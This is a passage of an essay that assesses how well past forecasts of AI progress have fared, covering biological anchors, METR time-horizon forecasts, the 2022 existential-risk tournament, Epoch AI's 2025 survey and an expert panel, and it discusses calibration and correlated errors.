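Even if METR is right, its finding should change some beliefs more than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly toward AI research being fully automated soon, because AI is already better at research than Davidson had realized and is improving faster. Davidson updates only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point. An explosion requires AI to improve itself fast enough that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power, and Davidson breaks this feedback loop into three links.

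The evidence is strongest for the link from capability to labor, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in useful research work. The next link, from labor to total research effort, depends on whether experiments run short of compute. If AI labor has roughly doubled the pace without much faster growth in compute, then compute was not a tight limit at this level. It could still become one later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only with larger training runs. METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

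The last link is from research effort to capability. Some of the recent progress may have come from more productive research, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research. Davidson updates only a little here, but someone who doubts that AI provided the extra labor should update more, because something else must then explain the faster progress. On nostalgebraist's reading, for example, the AI Futures Model correctly predicted little help from AI in 2026 but may have underestimated how much capability a given amount of research can produce.

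## How forecasts of AI progress made by each method have fared

The AI Futures Model is a growth model, and its miss on one measurement is too little evidence to compare the methods. A comparison needs more forecasts, including some made from reference classes and some made by people who used no formula. Many are now old enough to check, although only the inputs to the longest-range ones can be checked so far.

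### Early forecasts of transformative AI

Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of when AI would match human intelligence in general or become transformative, meaning it changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the forecasts are from the early 2020s, and the next table shows seven of the ten.

| Forecast | Based on | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
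| Biological anchors | Trends in computing power | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress toward simulating a brain | 1% | 25% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Elapsed time and reference classes | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps in economic growth | 3% | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insight-based model | Rate of past discoveries | 4% | 8% | after 3000 |
| Metaculus users | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
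| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 2043 |

The first two models are detailed and gave earlier dates than the next three, which rely on past cases and put much of their probability centuries away. Epoch AI thinks this most likely reflects futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. The judgment-based forecasts were mostly earlier still. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in other contests, had recently moved its dates earlier, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to the team giving more weight to inside-view models and less to outside-view ones.

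Epoch AI's staff disagreed about how much weight to give each of the five models. One staff member gave 83% to biological anchors, while another gave 50% to semi-informative priors. The mixture of the five models using the staff's average weights had a median date of 2089.

If transformative AI arrives by 2030, that will be only weak evidence for choosing between the biological anchors and semi-informative priors models. They gave that outcome probabilities of 8% and 6% respectively, so it would favor biological anchors, the more detailed model, by only 4 to 3. It would favor Samotsvety's judgment over biological anchors by 3.5 to 1.

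### Biological anchors in retrospect

Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, by comparison with biology. The comparisons include the computation that a human brain performs in a lifetime and all the computation that evolution used to produce the brain. The estimates ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, and Cotra weighted them by plausibility. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, had taken about 10²³. The model then projects the growth of effective compute from spending, chip prices and better algorithms. At a constant growth rate, the wait is

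years = log(compute needed / compute now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the approach has held up well but that its median, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. That judgment relies on current forecasts, because transformative AI has not yet arrived. In 2025, John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices but had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

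Scott Alexander, the blog's author, estimates the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. The next table applies the formula to that gap.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving 1.7-fold a year | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving 3-fold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| All corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

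Cotra's full model is more complicated and gave later dates, but correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years between the first and last rows. The 1.7 in the second row comes from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used for semi-informative priors. Cotra started from that study and lowered the rate, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve about ten times faster on some tasks than on others, and image recognition was one of the slow ones. The least accurate input in this detailed growth model was thus an analogy from a single field, and Cotra had warned that it had received the least research time.

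In 2023, Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, and its median forecast was 2043. Crox reran that version with the newer data and got 2030.

Correcting an input afterwards can make a model look better than it was. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion, so that a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision, which moved the median to 2040, made about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. The model could therefore have produced earlier dates, although that is not evidence that Cotra avoided them for social reasons.

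The researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticized the model for using single values instead of distributions for algorithmic progress and chip prices, which left out much of the parameter uncertainty. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

The dates in the reference-class forecasts from the same years look even later by today's standards, but forecasters cannot correct them in this way. The simplest semi-informative prior uses no data on chips or algorithms, so forecasters cannot use six more years of such data to identify which of its assumptions was wrong.

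### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts of METR's time horizon can be checked much sooner. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt explained why very fast progress now seemed less likely. Greenblatt had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 had reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

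Greenblatt also expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a horizon of about 16 hours in November 2026, when the leading systems had reached about 40 hours. METR's January task suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which would lift the forecast to about 24 hours. The forecast was still too low, but by less than one doubling, which is no more than METR's error for a single system.

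In a revision that Redwood Research had published by April 2026, Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. After one cut and one increase, the estimate was slightly above its early 2025 level. A reader of the August post had asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single system, and the reversal suggests that this was the case. Greenblatt described the new guesses as rather unstable too.

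Cotra's forecast of January 2026 was a more direct extrapolation. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Because the pace might have increased, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Counted from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in late November 2025, 13 months before the end of the forecast period, the three figures correspond to these doubling times:

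| Cotra's forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.2 months |
| Median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |

METR's estimate for systems since 2023, published the same month, was also 4.3 months, so the case Cotra treated as fairly optimistic was METR's central estimate for recent systems. The error came from giving too much weight to the long record since 2019, not from using an exponential.

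In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12-hour measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 literally, but thought it implausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months at the recent pace. Cotra added that the curve might bend upward because people can usually split a month-long project into smaller pieces, so an AI that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on much larger projects. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since dividing up a project well is itself a long task.

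Cotra's March guess of more than 100 hours may be too high. Reaching that from 12 hours requires a doubling time of about 3.3 months or less. If the horizon is 40 hours in late November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of the year. That is about one doubling above her January median and one below her March guess.

### The 2022 tournament

Growth curves played a smaller part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. It ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of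 these concerned AI, and the table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
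| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But all four depended on language models becoming much better at reasoning, so they are closer to one observation than to four. If they are counted as one observation of average strength, the ratio is only 2.8 to 1.

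The experts' lead on AI is less impressive because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

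Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

### The 2025 survey and the expert panel

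A group that expected much faster progress did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
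| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

OpenAI's o3 had already raised FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% around the time of the survey, so those two forecasts were easier than they look. The few dozen written explanations give some idea of the methods forecasters used. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores on the steep part of an S-curve soon approach the maximum, and their forecasts were too high. On Cybench, some relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend. The median forecast for three AI companies' combined annualized revenue was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters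 had extrapolated annual growth of two to three times, but the actual rate was nearly five times.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems. That condition was met a year later, in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. The experts were right to think it likely, but a 60% chance spread over 15 years at a constant rate gives only about 6% in the first year.

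The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos to its results with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

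Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is one doubling every seven months, the pace METR had published in March 2025. The panel's forecast therefore implied slower growth than Cotra's or Greenblatt's, although the panel made it later. In answer to another question, the experts gave an even chance of an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Reaching that from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would mean a further slowdown, to more than two years per doubling. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth of 50% horizons, the systems of November 2026 already had 80% horizons near 8 hours.

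Panelists gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These are forecasts of the panel's future opinion, which is not quite the same as the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after the blogger titotal and others criticized how it described answers to this kind of question, according to a notice on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

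Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks these groups in a similar order over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies predicted slightly too much progress, while Todd's own extrapolation predicted too little. In March 2025, Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. This well-known forecast, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, is still open.

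### The method or the inputs

Running one model with different people's inputs can help separate the two sources of error. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, did this with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a successor to biological anchors that estimates the compute requirement from how AI systems improve with scale. The last row of the table shows what the tournament's participants said when asked directly.

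| Probability of transformative AI by 2070 | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with each group's inputs | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Each group's own answer | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. The largest cause was the assumed growth in spending on training, which Epoch AI put at 34% to 91% a year and the superforecasters at 6% to 11%. The superforecasters' inputs took 23 percentage points off the model's probability of transformative AI by 2070, but the result was still 49 points above their own forecast. The experts' gap was also 49 points, so most of the disagreement came from something other than these inputs. Some people may have rejected the model, and others may have doubted that capable AI would raise world output by more than 15%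 in a year, as the survey's definition of transformative AI required.

The inputs to the growth model included outside-view arguments, which reason from past cases, as Cotra's figure for algorithms did. One team wrote that gains as large as the 44-fold improvement in image recognition usually "revert to the mean". Another noted that the cost of the largest training runs had been flat for a few years. Greenblatt forecast the dates of full automation by combining a measured trend with guesses about how long the later steps would take. Few forecasts in the record therefore test a single method.

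### How much the record can show

Most of the inaccurate forecasts predicted too little progress, including the sigmoid that newer systems overtook within months. However, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Greenblatt's early expectations for 2025 were too high. Growth models have predicted both too much and too little progress, depending on their inputs. Forecasts that relied on past cases or caution nearly always underestimated progress in AI capability, but the same caution would have improved the tournament's forecasts of climate technology.

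The forecast errors are also related. AI progress sped up in 2024, and everyone who had given a lot of weight to earlier years underestimated it on every measure. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates, and they treat this agreement as stronger evidence on the grounds that the methods are independent. But the people behind all three watch the same AI systems and read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

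A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from the 2050s to 2040 before most of the recent progress, and the title of Cotra's March 2026 post ends with "(again)". Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that a forecaster is adjusting too little each time, although a few could go the same way by chance.

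Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far been a poor guide to whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks was close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters. Cotra came third of 421 in that survey but abandoned a forecast for 2026 two months into the year.

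Short-range questions can at least build up a track record. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 as clearly resolved. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues find too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. One of the tournament questions that resolve next, in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.
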